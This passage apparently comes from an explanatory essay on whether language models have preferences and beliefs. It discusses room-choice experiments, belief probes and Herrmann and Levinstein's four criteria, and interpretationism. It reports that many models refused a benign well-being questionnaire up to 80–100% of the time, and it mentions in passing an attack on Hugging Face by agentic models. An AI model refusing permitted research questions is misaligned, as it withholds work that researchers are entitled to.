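When Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 could explore freely, their behaviour matched what they had said. When the other room paid ten times as much, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favourite room, but the two Sonnet models switched to reading the criticism. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by walking in and out of the room.

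The models' use of coins is hard to interpret, because coins bought nothing except entry and Tagliabue and Dung did not tell the models whether to save them. A model could also pay once and keep reading, so 200 coins were more than enough. Sonnet 4 failed to understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left. We can infer a preference from what an agent pays only if we know what it thinks it is paying, as with the Kenyan parents and their water.

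The match between a model's words and behaviour is also weaker evidence than it would be for an animal that both called for food and walked towards it. A model playing a thoughtful character who loves philosophy will say that it loves philosophy when asked, and will write that it is going to the philosophy room. Tagliabue and Dung reason that when independent measures agree, they probably measure the same thing, but both of these measures depend on text the model produces.

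Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, and the answers generally changed when they added irrelevant instructions, such as putting a flower after every word. Many other models could not take part because they refused up to 80–100% of the time, which Tagliabue and Dung attribute to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. If developers train a model to deny or claim feelings, its answers are not evidence of whether it has them.

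### Looking for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the standard ways to find out what people believe work badly for language models. One way is to pay forecasters according to their accuracy. A forecaster who announces a probability of $x$ for rain receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.3 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.3 and only 75 cents from announcing 0.5, and in general forecasters expect the most money from announcing their actual credence. But a language model cannot receive the money, and there is no reason to assume that it would want it.

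Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models produced too little behaviour to interpret, because they only output text. Models that operate other programs now produce much more, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but that behaviour depends on their goals as well as their beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to classify the sentence as true or false from the activations alone. This is like using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes what they are reading. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, and a model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

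The first is accuracy. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, so most of the beliefs we find should be true, at least on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. But accuracy is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

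Coherence requires that the beliefs roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and that rewording a sentence does not change them. A researcher can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is also too weak a criterion. What most Westerners believe may be nearly as coherent as the truth, so a probe could detect that instead.

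Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this requirement partly for the researcher's convenience. A model might track truth in many different ways, which would make it hard to read. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this when models seemed to mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

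The last criterion, use, requires that the model use the representation to decide what to write. This criterion is the closest to the role of beliefs in decision theory. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler experiment, in which they altered the activations that seemed to mark truth while a model judged whether statements were true.

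The probabilities that a model states raise the same question. We could ask for its probabilities of rain and of no rain and check that they add up to 1. We could then give it the four utilities from the umbrella table and ask what to do. If its stated probability of rain guides its choice, it should recommend the umbrella when that probability is above 0.25 and not when it is below. Supplying the utilities fixes the goal, as Richens and colleagues did in their theorem about world models, so the choice can reveal the belief. A model might state probabilities that add up to 1 but have no effect on what it recommends.

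Mazeika and colleagues found some indirect evidence that beliefs guide choices. In capable models, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average utility of the possible winners, although the question mentioned no probabilities. The models also valued steps such as working hard roughly in line with how likely they were to lead to a good result. The fit was much worse when the calculation assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. These results suggest that the models combine values with some knowledge of what leads to what, but they don't show where that knowledge is or whether it would meet the four criteria.

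### Is interpretation enough?

Interpretationism is the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett is a well-known defender of a view of this kind. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter has to start by assuming that most of the other person's beliefs are true, a rule called the principle of charity. In David Lewis's version, we should also attribute to the person the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training.

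Charity is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It rules out the interpretation that the agent with the umbrella wants to get soaked, because the agent would then fail at everything it tries. But charity is harder to apply to a language model. No person has had evidence and training like a language model's, so Lewis's version of charity gives little guidance about which errors to expect.

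Critics object that interpretationism makes belief too easy to have. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. An interpretationist can reply that attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat adds nothing to a simple description of how it works, whereas nobody can predict a language model by calculating with its billions of internal numbers. This is a good reason to talk about the model's beliefs and desires, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to think that the model has them.

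Other critics, including Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, doubt that language models have beliefs, arguing in part that a basic language model only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped. A model could likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The reply shows only that this is possible. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that attributing beliefs to a model will probably not be useful if none of its representations meets their criteria.

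Shanahan himself offers a compromise. In a footnote to *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he recalls the suggestion that we can speak fairly freely of what a chatbot believes and wants if we treat it as playing a part. Someone who only wants to predict the next reply in a conversation can then interpret the character and ignore the program. But a company that runs the same model under thousands of prompts needs to know what stays the same across characters. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the forced-choice and four-room tests with many characters.
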